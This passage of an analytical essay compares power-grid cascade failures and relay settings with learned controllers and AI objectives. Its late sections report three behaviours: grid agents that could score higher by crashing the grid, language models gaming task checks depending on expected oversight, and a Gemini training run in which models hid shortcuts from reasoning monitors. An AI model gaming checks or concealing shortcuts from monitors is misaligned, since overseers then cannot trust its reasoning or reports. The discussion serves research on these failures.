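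The term can also be too broad, since almost every rule omits something its author cares about and could therefore be called misspecified. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against this because an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe. Its safety depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. Investigators should therefore determine whether a failure came from the specification, the learning or the execution before blaming the objective. At Dybvad, for example, someone typed a delay of 0.00 seconds instead of infinity. Calling that a misspecified objective would obscure the fact that it was an error in carrying out the design.

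The best argument for the term is that "wrong setting" implies that a right one exists. In the three-line example, no single power limit is right both when someone is about to shed load and when nobody is, because each relay measures 135 megawatts either way. A limit of 100 megawatts blacks out the city even if load shedding is seconds away. A limit of 140 keeps the lines in service, but if nobody sheds load, they may overheat and sag into trees.

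The term "flawed requirement" avoids this problem, because a requirement can cover the whole grid. But it does not indicate where the flaw is, and different flaws need different remedies. A poor proxy needs another measurement or a differently shaped trip region. Missing cases need a wider study. If the objective leaves out other owners' losses, the remedy requires someone responsible for more than one owner's equipment, because an owner who counts only its own losses may study the stressed grid carefully and still keep the dangerous setting.

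The term "misspecified objective" adds little for the mistakes in Denmark, where "wrong setting" is accurate and simpler. It is more useful where each owner's choice is sensible on its own terms, as with the data centres in Virginia that moved to backup power after three voltage dips. It also suggests recording with each setting which cases the engineer considered and whose losses the engineer counted, a practical step that the older terms allow but do not prompt. With such a record, a reviewer before August 2003 could have checked whether anyone had considered an overload on the Sammis-Star line.

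## Would better settings or wider coordination have stopped the cascades?

A reviewer who found that nobody had considered an overload on the Sammis-Star line could have asked for a different relay setting. It is harder to say whether that would have stopped the blackout, because that depends on how much a relay can detect from its own location and on what the grid would have done if the line had stayed in service.

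### What local measurements can distinguish

A distance relay can use more than the size of the apparent impedance to distinguish load from short circuits. The two usually differ in other ways too, though each difference has exceptions.

| Feature | Ordinary load | Short circuit | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between voltage and current | usually below 45 degrees | near the line's own angle, about 85 degrees | faults with high resistance, load with a large reactive share |
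| Balance between the three conductors | nearly equal currents | unequal, unless the fault joins all three | balanced faults |
| Speed of change | gradual, or a modest step when another line opens | a large jump within about one cycle | fast power swings |

A load-blocking element uses the angle. The engineer enters a second region that covers the expected load, such as all readings above 40 ohms at angles of up to 45 degrees. Zone 3 cannot trip the line while the reading is in that region, even if the reading is also inside zone 3's circle. On the hypothetical 345-kilovolt line with a reach of 110 ohms, this would block the trip at 57 ohms and 30 degrees but allow it for a solid fault at 57 ohms and 85 degrees. Most faults involve only one or two conductors, so the relay can also treat unequal currents as evidence of a fault and lift the block.

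Using a load-blocking element can work better than shrinking the circle. Even the 78-ohm circle, which meets the 150 percent rule, loses most of its margin at low voltage and a load angle of 45 degrees. The element would prevent trips under such a load and keep the longer reach for solid faults.

Some balanced faults are still hard to distinguish from load. If a fault joins all three conductors at the far end of the 40-ohm line through a resistance of 40 ohms, with no current from the other end, the relay measures about 59 ohms at an angle of 42 degrees, and the load-blocking element wrongly prevents a trip. Balanced faults with this much resistance are rare, so many engineers would accept the risk.

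A slow voltage collapse can cause the opposite error, tripping a healthy line. As the voltage falls, motors may draw more reactive power, which increases the load angle. At 80 percent voltage and 60 degrees, a load of 1,500 MVA gives a reading of 51 ohms, outside the blocked angles but well inside the 110-ohm circle, so the relay would trip. A relay might detect a gradual collapse from the speed of change, but the last step can be sudden, as it probably was on Sammis-Star when the Dale-West Canton line opened.

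Power swings can produce exactly the same impedance as a fault. Suppose two groups of generators have equal voltages and a total reactance X between them. The relay is at a reactance X_s from the nearer group, and δ is the angle between the two groups' voltages. Ignoring resistance in the network, the relay measures:

resistance = (X / 2) × cot(δ / 2)

reactance = X / 2 − X_s

If X is 100 ohms and X_s is 30, the reactance stays at 20 ohms while the resistance falls from 50 ohms at 90 degrees to 29 at 120 and zero at 180. The reading at 180 degrees matches a solid fault halfway along the 40-ohm line.

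To distinguish a power swing from a short circuit, swing-blocking elements measure how long the relay's reading takes to cross a band around the trip region. If the angle between the generators grows by one full turn per second, the resistance takes 83 milliseconds to fall from 50 to 29 ohms. A short circuit would cause the same change in about 17 milliseconds, one cycle at 60 hertz, but so would a swing at five turns per second. Even when the relay identifies a swing correctly, its reading at 120 degrees does not show whether the generators will recover or lose step, because that depends on their speeds and on the rest of the network.

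Local measurements also don't show what a trip will do elsewhere. Suppose a line carries 800 megawatts, and the only parallel line is rated for 1,100. If the parallel line carries 200 megawatts, it can take over the whole flow. If it carries 700, the trip pushes it to 1,500, which is above its rating. The first line's relay can measure the same voltage and current in both cases. Hasan, Chhokra and colleagues identify this lack of a system-wide view as a possible cause of cascades in *A Simulation Testbed for Cascade Analysis*.

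A relay at a solar plant could measure whether the plant is absorbing reactive power, in which case disconnecting it will tend to raise the grid's voltage. But the relay would still not measure how close neighbouring plants are to their limits.

A grid operator can have a wider view than a relay and still not know that the relay is about to trip. Albustami and Taha point out that a plant's overvoltage relay often measures the voltage behind a transformer, while the operator monitors the transmission voltage.

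Better logic can make relays much better at distinguishing load from faults, which supports the engineers' view. But the relays would still lack information about the rest of the grid, which is the kind of missing feedback Leveson describes in her model.

### Shedding 1,500 megawatts in Ohio

Disconnecting load might have prevented the 2003 Sammis-Star trip without any change to the relay. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the line tripped at 16:05:57 would have raised the voltage at Star from 90.8 to 95.9 percent of nominal and reduced the line's current from 120 to 101 percent of its rating. The Task Force concluded that this could have averted the blackout.

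The effect on the relay follows from the ratio of voltage to current. If the voltage at Sammis had risen in the same proportion as at Star, the apparent impedance would have increased by a factor of:

(95.9 / 90.8) × (120 / 101) = 1.25

A reading of 57 ohms would have risen to about 71. The shed load would have been about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout affected.

This is good evidence that operators could have stopped the main cascade before it began, but weaker evidence that the rest of the afternoon would have gone well, because northern Ohio had already lost many lines and FirstEnergy's operators still lacked a reliable picture of their grid. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the operators did not try to shed load, and some companies' control centres could not shed load even manually.

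Automatic relays could have shed load using only local voltage measurements, but they would have needed the right setting. The simulator described in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) sheds load when the voltage stays below 87 percent for half a second. A relay at Star with that limit would not have acted when the voltage was 90.8 percent. A limit of 92 percent would have worked there, but it might also disconnect customers during disturbances that the grid would recover from on its own.

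The Task Force had no comparable calculation for shorter zone 3 reaches. It only inferred that there might have been time to shed load if the lines had tripped more slowly. The best-supported counterfactual for 2003 therefore favours Leveson's view, because a control action was available and nobody took it. Better settings might also have limited the blackout.

### Reactive power and inertia in Spain

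The expert panel on the Iberian blackout simulated changes to the grid. Power Magazine reports that more reactive power margin could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

Inertia comes mainly from the heavy rotating parts of conventional generators. It slows changes in frequency, but it does not remove the imbalance that causes them. If a constant power imbalance P starts to accelerate one part of a grid relative to another, the angle between them grows roughly as:

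δ = P × t² / (2 × M)

Under a simple rule in which the time the grid takes to reach a given angle grows with the square root of inertia, doubling inertia lengthens that time by only 41 percent. The alternating-current lines to France opened 5.1 seconds after the first Badajoz trip, so by this rule twice the inertia would have delayed their opening by about two seconds. The panel similarly explains that generator trips quickly weakened the forces that hold the two areas in step. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that this would have happened "even with significantly higher inertia values".

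Red Eléctrica (2025) had also rejected low inertia as the cause, saying that the level that day was above ENTSO-E's recommendation. The grid operator had an interest in this conclusion because critics said it had scheduled too few conventional power stations. The panel's result supports Red Eléctrica on inertia but does not settle the dispute over scheduling, because another conventional station would also have added voltage control, which could have mattered.

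Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual action was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only automatic voltage control could have acted quickly enough, using generators, direct-current links or STATCOMs, which are power-electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power. Just before the voltage rose, conventional units in southern Spain were absorbing only 74 Mvar of reactive power. Wind and solar plants there were absorbing 2,300 Mvar, but they ran at a fixed power factor, so they could not respond to the voltage.

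The voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute, but the panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kilovolts of that rise. The conclusion that more reactive power would have helped is still plausible, because the part of the rise that the models missed makes the need for control greater. But it would be risky to use those models to calculate exactly how much reactive power was needed.

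A presentation from a Cambridge research group, EPRG (2026), lists poor overvoltage protection and too few means of dynamic voltage control among the reasons for the inadequate response. It reports that only 10 conventional plants were providing dynamic support, few of them in the south. To separate the effects of the two problems, researchers need a model in which they can change the relays and the voltage control independently.

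### Simulations that vary the settings

Albustami and Taha built such a model on a test grid with 2,000 nodes. They weakened the connections between one area and the rest of the grid to imitate Iberia, and modelled the area's 26 wind and solar plants with their overvoltage relays. The relays' main limit was 10 percent above normal voltage for one second. The model also included automatic load shedding and 1,720 megawatts of small solar installations with their own limits.

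The simulation then cut the output of the large plants by 708 megawatts over 48 seconds. In the main run, the voltage behind the most exposed plant's transformer started 1 percentage point below the relay's limit. The table shows the results of changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | First large plant trips | Large plants' output lost before separation | Area separates |
|---|---|---|---|
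| Main run | 15.2 s | 3,209 MW | 19.2 s |
| Relay delay of 0.05 seconds | 14.2 s | 5,253 MW | 16.5 s |
| Starting margin of 2 points | 22.7 s | 2,597 MW | 32.7 s |
| Starting margin of 3 points | 42.2 s | 1,036 MW | 59.4 s |
| Starting margin of 4 points | 79.5 s | 310 MW | 81.7 s |
| No overvoltage relays on large plants | never | none | 84.2 s |
| Large plants adjust reactive power to voltage | never | none | never |

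With 4 points of margin, the plants lost before separation had only a tenth of the output lost in the main run, but the area still separated and collapsed. Only voltage control kept it connected for the full 100 seconds of the run. This favours Leveson's view that the danger came from inadequate control, and weakens the claim that better settings would have been enough.

The settings still matter. The extra margin delayed separation by more than a minute, which fast automatic equipment could have used. In the run without overvoltage relays on the large plants, the area separated but survived as an island, so the relays' trips helped turn a separation into a collapse. That does not mean owners should remove the relays, because the surviving grid might have damaged equipment that the relays protect.

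The successful run also depended on the settings. With voltage control, the highest voltage at any relay was just under 109.9 percent, and the limit was 110 percent. With a slightly lower limit, a relay could have tripped a plant despite the better control.

The model's voltage rises more slowly than the Iberian grid's did, its connection to the rest of the system is stronger, and it loses generation faster once the trips begin. The first plant to trip is in the model's Seville area rather than in Granada. In the runs with larger margins, the area separates after a growing oscillation instead of within the first few swings. The delays in the table are therefore poor estimates of how much time Spain would have gained.

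In *Simulating the stochastic dynamics and cascade failure of power networks* (2018), Matthews, Stadie and colleagues included line trips in a simulation of a 145-node grid with small random changes in demand. They removed one important line and set a low overload limit on the others. After 164 seconds, a random fluctuation tripped another line, and the whole network soon failed. Because they chose the low limit to produce rapid failures, the run is weak evidence of how often real cascades occur. It does illustrate their point that a grid can pass a stability study that omits relays and still be fragile once the study includes them.

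They also describe a conflict over where to set the limit. Equipment owners tend to favour disconnecting early to prevent damage, while grid operators favour disconnecting late to keep customers supplied. A simulation can estimate the effects of each choice, but someone still has to decide how much equipment damage to risk.

More unwanted trips do not always mean a larger cascade. Meyur simulated severe faults on a regional US grid, running each case 20 times with randomly chosen hidden failures in the relays. In some cases, a higher rate of hidden failures led to fewer lost substations, possibly because early trips sometimes cut off an unstable part of the grid before it affects the rest. If so, a rule that always delays tripping could make some disturbances worse.

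### The case for wider coordination

Wider coordination could provide the information that individual relays lack. In the 300-node simulation by Hines and Talukdar, a controller with information about the whole grid prevented a near-total blackout. They later proposed giving this work to cooperating software agents at different points of the grid. Each agent would exchange information with others and take their costs into account, so an agent near an overloaded line could request small changes elsewhere that would relieve it.

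After the 2003 blackout, Jay Apt and colleagues made a broader case in Issues in Science and Technology for national data standards, regular simulator training, reliable ways to shed load, and a national coordination centre that could back up regional control rooms. They took air traffic control as their model because it had become much safer while still allowing for individual mistakes.

They estimated that putting a $25,000 sensor on every 10 miles of the 157,000 miles of US transmission lines, and replacing each one every five years, would cost $100 million a year. By these figures, the sensors themselves account for about $79 million, which leaves some room for other costs. They put the annual cost of blackouts at roughly ten times the $100 million, so the sensors would pay for themselves if they prevented a tenth of that cost. But sensors can help prevent blackouts only if operators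 or automatic systems act on the data.

Albustami and Taha's assessment method could help operators act before the first trip. They applied it to 74 possible events on their stressed 2,000-node grid, including plant trips and sudden drops in output. The method flagged 46 as dangerous, including all 33 that proved dangerous in full simulations. At least 11 of the warnings were false, but missing a dangerous event would be worse. The calculation took 220 seconds on one processor core, which is fast enough to repeat during the day.

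To use this method, operators would need the settings of relays they do not own. A rule requiring owners to share those settings could reduce the risk before anyone built a new control system. Adaptive relays, which change their settings as the grid changes, would need similar information and could make matters worse if that information was wrong.

### How coordination can move the risk

Coordination also creates new ways to fail. Suppose a scheme needs measurements from 20 substations, and each measurement is available 99.9 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all 20 are available only about 98 percent of the time. Designers can add spare channels or let the scheme work with partial data, but a storm or power cut can disable the main and spare channels together, when operators most need them. In the Iberian blackout, local network companies and generators lost voice communication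 during the restoration, though the transmission operators' own systems kept working.

Apt and colleagues note that in 2003 companies could not interpret some of the data they received because they had not kept track of changes others had made to the grid. A fast controller using an outdated model could repeat a mistake across a whole region.

Hasan and colleagues simulated combined protection failures on a 14-node grid with its lines loaded to 70 percent of capacity. When relays cleared a short circuit on one line normally, nothing else happened. When a breaker stuck during the same fault, several other lines became overloaded and tripped. A false relay trip 1.5 seconds later overloaded more lines. A wide-area scheme, which the simulation did not include, would add devices and signals that could fail in similar combinations.

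The clearest real example of coordination reducing one risk while increasing another comes from the half hour before the Iberian blackout. Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol to stop the power oscillations, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the measures as successful. The measures also raised the voltage, although it stayed within the operating range. The operators followed the protocol correctly, but it was meant to stop oscillations, not to preserve voltage margin.

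This supports Perrow's warning that a safeguard can interact harmfully with another part of the system. Leveson can also explain it, as a protocol that left out a constraint. The difference affects what to do next, because adding voltage limits to the protocol would solve the known problem, but Perrow would expect another unforeseen interaction to remain.

### Small blackouts and large ones

The strongest statistical support for Perrow's concern comes from the sizes of blackouts. Meyur cites an analysis of more than 400 US blackouts from 1984 to 1999 that found a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are more common than one would expect if failures were independent. Newman, Carreras and colleagues, in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, similarly report that the sizes follow a power law over much of their range:

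frequency of blackouts larger than S is proportional to S^(−a)

If a is 1, blackouts above 5,000 megawatts are a tenth as common as blackouts above 500. If sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 500 megawatts, blackouts above 5,000 would be about 8,100 times rarer than those above 500. Safety planners who assumed the exponential distribution would badly underestimate how often the larger blackouts happen.

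Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation*, connect the power law to how heavily the grid is loaded. In several models, the risk of a cascade rises sharply at a critical loading, and blackout sizes follow a power law there. A real grid may stay near this point because spare capacity costs money. Growing demand pushes the grid towards it, and owners upgrade the grid after failures.

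Carreras, Lynch and Newman (2003) argue that after a safety measure, the grid can settle into a new balance in which blackouts of all sizes may be rarer but the ratio of large to small ones stays the same. Measures against small blackouts can sometimes make large ones more frequent.

A small increase in the frequency of large blackouts could cancel the benefit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a grid has ten blackouts of 100 megawatts a year and one of 50,000 megawatts every 25 years. The average loss is 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000 megawatts a year. A new control scheme halves the number of small blackouts, but it also makes companies confident enough to load their lines more heavily, and the large blackout now comes every 20 years. The average loss is now 500 + 2,500 = 3,000 megawatts a year, the same as before. Operators would quickly notice the drop in small blackouts, but it could take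 many decades to detect that large ones had become more frequent.

This is a serious argument against judging a scheme by its everyday performance. It doesn't rule out every scheme, because the effect depends on how companies respond, and a regulator could require them to keep the added margin instead of using it to carry more power. The power law suggests that failures influence one another, but engineers and Leveson accept that too, so it doesn't prove Perrow's theory.

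A much larger simulation partly supports the engineers. *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) models the power grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines. The simulations covered 46 sets of conditions from 2008 to 2013, and each cascade began with the removal of three lines. Across all the runs, only 10.8 percent of the links between substations failed from overload, and about 2 percent of all links accounted for roughly 85 percent of those failures.

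If so few lines are dangerous, engineers could focus on reviewing and upgrading them. But the model trips lines when they overheat and does not include distance relays. It could therefore miss lines like those in Michigan in 2003, which were below their overload level when they tripped, according to NERC's simulation. Yang and colleagues also did not simulate how companies would use the grid after the upgrades, so their result does not address Carreras and colleagues' concern.

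### A test that could separate the views

The views imply different results, so researchers could test them by running one detailed model of a large grid with actual relay settings, communication failures and many different starting events. They would compare the present settings with corrected ones, then add coordinated voltage control and load shedding. They would also simulate several decades in which demand grows and companies respond to each improvement.

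| View | Corrected settings alone | After adding coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings | most large cascades disappear | little further improvement |
| Leveson | cascades slow down, but many still happen | most disappear if the controls cover the whole hazard |
| Perrow | some known cascades disappear | small blackouts fall, but new combinations keep causing large ones |

The Iberian simulations come closest to this test, and their results best match the prediction from Leveson's view. They cover only one kind of cascade over less than two minutes, so they cannot test Perrow's prediction about new combinations or the way companies use added safety margins.

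Researchers could also test the settings view on real grids without waiting for another large blackout. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) describes a measure of how line outages spread, written λ. In a simple version, each outage causes λ further outages on average. As long as λ is below 1, the expected total from one initial outage is:

1 / (1 − λ)

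λ is the average number of further outages that each outage directly triggers. If λ is 0.5, one initial outage leads to an average of two in total, and if it is 0.9, the average total is ten. Researchers could calculate λ from ordinary outage records and compare lines whose owners corrected their zone 3 settings early with similar lines whose owners did so later. If λ fell only after the corrections, that would strongly support the view that better settings would have stopped the cascades.

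The measure requires researchers to sort outages into successive rounds, but real outages are not neatly separated. In Michigan in 2003, three lines tripped within 0.6 seconds, too close together to tell from timing alone which trip caused which. Researchers would need to combine the outage records with relay logs and simulations. They would also have to choose comparison lines with similar loads, because a line that runs further below its limits after an upgrade would have a lower λ regardless of its relay setting.

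## Do learned controllers fail in the same way?

A conventional relay's setting is only analogous to an AI system's objective. But some engineers now train relays and other grid controllers with a reward function, a numerical score that defines good behaviour, and their results test the comparison more directly.

### How a controller learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it receives measurements and chooses an action, and a formula written by its designers returns a reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time:

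total = R_1 + γ × R_2 + γ² × R_3 + ...

R_1 is the reward at the first step, R_2 at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many agents estimate this total for each possible action and take the one with the highest estimate.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained relays in this way for local networks in *Nested Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Protective Relays in Power Distribution Systems*. Each relay measured only its own voltage and current. It earned 120 points for tripping on a fault in its own section and lost 150 for tripping when there was no fault. For each step it stayed closed, it earned 3 points in normal conditions and lost 3 during a fault in its section.

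With a conventional relay, the engineer strikes the balance between dependability and security in the setting. Here the rewards do that. Let p be the probability that there is a fault in the relay's section, and suppose the only alternative is that there is no fault at all. Counting only the immediate reward, tripping is the better choice if:

120 × p − 150 × (1 − p) > −3 × p + 3 × (1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 55 percent.

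A year later, Wu, Kalathil and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Robust Protection in DER-Rich Distribution Grids*, tested an improved version of the learned relay on 5,000 simulated faults in a network with solar power. It missed 16, while a conventional overcurrent relay missed 773. Neither tripped in 5,000 cases without a fault. Part of the gap comes from the conventional relay's outdated setting, which the researchers had chosen for the same network without solar power. There it missed only 21 faults in 5,000. But the currents from faults and ordinary load also overlapped, so no single current limit could have separated them completely, whereas the learned relay could also use the pattern of recent measurements.

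### A relay trained on recordings

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection* (2026), Oelhaf, Luce and colleagues trained and tested a relay on 4,507 simulated recordings from a network with 15 line segments. Each recording lasts half a second, and a disturbance begins after a tenth of a second. The disturbance is a fault in 4,353 recordings and a harmless event, such as a switching operation, in the other 154.

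This relay used data from much more of the grid than a distance relay does. It received voltages and currents from 29 line ends, along with the apparent impedances calculated from them. At each moment it could trip any one of the 15 line segments or wait.

The agent learned from a fixed archive, so it could not try actions and observe their effects. An agent trained this way can badly overestimate the value of actions that are rare in its archive. To counter this, Oelhaf and colleagues used a method that lowers the estimated value of such actions, and varied the size of the reduction.

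The default rewards were:

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| trip the faulted line | +5 |
| wait after a disturbance that is not a fault | +5 |
| wait before the disturbance or during a fault | 0 |
| trip the wrong line, or trip when there is no fault | −100 |

By the same calculation as for the 2019 relay, tripping raises the expected reward only if the agent is more than 95 percent certain that there is a fault and that it has identified the right line. In theory, this should make the agent very cautious about tripping.

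The researchers tested the agent on 225 recordings held out of training, 214 with faults and 11 without. They scored the results in two ways. The first, the F1 score, counts every moment separately. It rises when the agent picks the right line at more moments during faults, or trips at fewer moments when there is no fault. The second counts only the first trip in each recording, because a better decision later cannot undo the opening of a breaker.

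| Version | F1 score | Right line first | Wrong line first | No trip | Trips in the 11 cases without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | 0.964 | 210 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| rare actions marked down more | 0.974 | 197 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| rare actions marked down less | 0.902 | 200 | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| reward of 50 for correct actions | 0.961 | 209 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| false-trip penalty of 10 or 200 | 0.964 | 210 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
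| later rewards count for more | 0.970 | 211 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The version with the best F1 score chose the right line first in 92 percent of faults, while the default version, which had a lower F1 score, did so in 98 percent. An engineer who chose by F1 score would have installed a relay that disconnects the wrong line 15 times instead of once. The F1 score is therefore a poor measure of how well a relay does its job, whether or not the reward function is a good one.

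The false trips are also hard to see in the F1 score. The default version tripped at only 2 percent of the moments without a fault, but each recording contains about 4,500 decisions, and a single wrong one opens the breaker. That version tripped in 8 of the 11 cases without a fault.

In 2020, Wu and colleagues suggested requiring several trip decisions in a row as a partial remedy. A conventional relay's time delay has much the same effect. The default relay would have time for several decisions, since in 95 percent of its correct trips it chose the line within 1.7 milliseconds of the fault.

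### Why a harsher penalty changed nothing

Oelhaf and colleagues also trained versions of the agent with false-trip penalties of 10 and 200 points. If the agent had followed its reward function, it would have needed 75 percent certainty before tripping with the smaller penalty and 98 percent with the larger one, but both versions behaved exactly like the default.

The reason is that the archive contained no example of a trip before the disturbance or in a recording without a fault. The agent never received the penalty for those trips during training, so the penalty's size made no difference. The researchers had added examples of tripping the wrong line during a fault, so the agent could learn that those trips were penalized.

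No version tripped before the disturbance began, so the agents had learned to wait in ordinary operation. The false trips happened during harmless disturbances, which made up only 3 percent of the recordings and probably resemble faults more closely than ordinary operation does.

This failure differs from that of the Sammis-Star relay in 2003, which followed its setting exactly. The learned relay's reward function penalised false trips heavily, but training did not teach the agent to avoid them. Among protection failures, this more closely resembles a hidden failure in the narrow sense, since the flaw showed only when a disturbance occurred.

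The version in which later rewards count for more made two fewer false trips than the default. Oelhaf and colleagues suggest that waiting leads to further rewards, whereas a trip ends the sequence. If waiting earned 5 points at every step forever, the total would be:

5 / (1 − γ)

This is 100 points at the default γ of 0.95 and 500 at 0.99. The researchers regard the explanation as plausible but not established.

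The study was small, and 8 false trips in 11 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43 to 90 percent. The researchers trained each version from only one random starting point and added the version with a γ of 0.99 after seeing the first results. They also did not run a conventional relay on the same recordings, so the study does not show whether the learned relay is worse than the equipment it might replace.

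The recordings also do not change when the agent trips a line, so the next measurements are the same as if the line had stayed in service. The agent therefore could not learn that a trip shifts load onto other lines, the effect that made the 2003 trips so harmful. Its score did not measure this effect, and its reward function did not include customers.

### Agents that run a whole grid

Researchers also train agents to operate a grid, and a badly chosen reward can cause the kind of failure that the comparison predicts. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) trained agents to change how lines, generators and loads connect inside five simulated substations. Each run is set to cover a week in 2,016 five-minute steps, but it ends early if the grid blacks out or any customer's demand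 goes unmet.

They warn that an agent whose rewards are mostly negative may learn to crash the grid early. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step because of power losses on the lines. If it runs the grid for the whole week, it loses 2,016 points. If it causes a blackout in the first step, it loses 1 point plus whatever penalty the designers set for a blackout, so it scores higher by causing the blackout when that penalty is below 2,015 points. The overload relays in the earlier three-line example had a similar flaw.

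To prevent this, Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues designed a reward that is almost always positive:

R = (MaxLoss − Loss) / MaxLoss

MaxLoss is the cost of all the power generated, and Loss is the cost of the part that does not reach customers. Both use the same price, so it cancels out and the reward is the power delivered divided by the power generated. If power stations generate 100 megawatts and customers receive 97, the agent earns 0.97 points for that time step. Over a week that adds up to about 1,956 points, and an early crash would forfeit most of them.

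The new reward removes the incentive to crash, but it still does not account for how many customers lose supply, which operators care about. A run ends the same way whether one customer is cut off or all of them are, so the researchers gave the agent no action for disconnecting customers. The agent could not have shed 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron, a step that might have averted the 2003 blackout.

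Some requirements were handled outside the reward with a mask, which sets the probability of a forbidden action, such as switching a line under maintenance, to zero. Unlike a penalty, a mask cannot be outweighed by other rewards. It also works when the training data contain no example of the forbidden action, which is where the false-trip penalty failed. But the controller must be able to check the condition that triggers the mask. A relay cannot mask every trip that would occur without a fault, because it has to infer whether there is a fault. Engineers could still mask trips in a defined load region, as a load-blocking element does in a conventional relay.

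The researchers also trained some agents against an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning. Leaving the grid alone was enough to complete only 3 of the 20 test weeks. With one way of describing the grid to the agent, agents trained against the opponent took an average of about 0.1 million steps to learn to complete each of the two weeks kept out of training. Agents trained without it took about 1.5 million, although this figure varied widely between runs. Like a wider set of design cases for a relay, the opponent exposes the agent to a stressed grid during training.

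Designing a reward takes a lot of judgement. Peter and Korkali (2024) tried several versions of the reward function for an earlier agent in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The version they chose adds together a reward for taking no action, a reward that grows with survival time and a penalty for each line loaded above a threshold. If the penalty were the only term, the agent would gain by disconnecting an overloaded line, as an overload relay does, because an open line carries no load. The other two terms discourage this, because most actions lower the score and a blackout ends the survival reward.

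More recently, Gao and colleagues (2025, cited in Oelhaf and colleagues) built physical knowledge into the same cautious learning method and used it to control the tripping of generators.

### Searching for a high score

The danger of an early crash comes from training, which conventional relays don't go through. An engineer chooses a conventional relay's reach from a few candidates and can work out what each would do. Training adjusted 853,604 numbers in the default learned relay in whatever direction improved its score. If a reward function gives a higher score for causing a blackout, training can produce a controller that causes one, even though nobody intended it.

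The difference is smaller once training stops. A learned relay with fixed parameters is no longer being optimized, and it applies the same rule to each new measurement, as a conventional relay does. But nobody can read its rule the way they can read a conventional relay's settings. A few numbers define a zone 3 circle, so a reviewer can calculate how the relay would respond to a load that has never occurred. NERC's 2004 review relied on this kind of calculation.

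For the learned relay, engineers depend mainly on tests. If it makes no false trips in n independent tests, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about:

3 / n

Showing that a learned controller trips falsely in fewer than one in 1,000 harmless disturbances would take about 3,000 tests without an error, and the result would apply only to disturbances like those tested. A readable rule doesn't guarantee safe behavior either, since the settings that spread the 2003 blackout were all readable.

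Even after training, a language model's behaviour can depend on how it expects its work to be judged. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports experiments on models that pass a task's checks without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended partly on what it had been led to believe about oversight, how capable the grader was and whether partial success would earn credit. A conventional relay gives the same response to the same readings whether or not anyone will review the trip.

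### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported a clear example of a system adapting to the measure used to judge it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model is taking shortcuts to earn reward without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning.

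*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, wording associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, the total rose from 1,000 at the start to 1,260 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. Anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem grew.

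A comparison by Google supports this reading. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The evidence still comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A relay does not change when its owner counts misoperations differently, so it cannot respond in this way, but the owner can. Owners classify their own relays' trips, so a fine for every reported misoperation might lead them to report fewer without correcting any settings. NERC reduces this incentive by keeping its misoperation data separate from its compliance checks. Google similarly avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful for finding problems.

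### Agents that each serve one user

Like a relay that protects one line, an AI agent that works for one person can do its job well and still leave the group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five language models in 77 scenarios where several users shared a limited resource. It compared a single coordinator agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some of the teams allowed agents to message each other.

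The table gives the results for the model Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|
| computing budget for researchers | 64 | 30 |
| queue for adding code before a deadline | 92 | 81 |
| appointment calendar of a full clinic | 84 | 71 |

In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

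Relays that use only local measurements most resemble the teams without messages. With the computing budget, such teams of Claude Opus 5 agents reached 7 percent of the best outcome. No agent was responsible for ranking everyone's jobs, much as no zone 3 relay in 2003 was responsible for keeping enough lines in service. Adding a team lead and telling it to rank the jobs by value raised the results above the coordinator's for groups of four and eight users. This fits Leveson's view that a constraint on the whole system needs a controller with the authority and information to enforce it.

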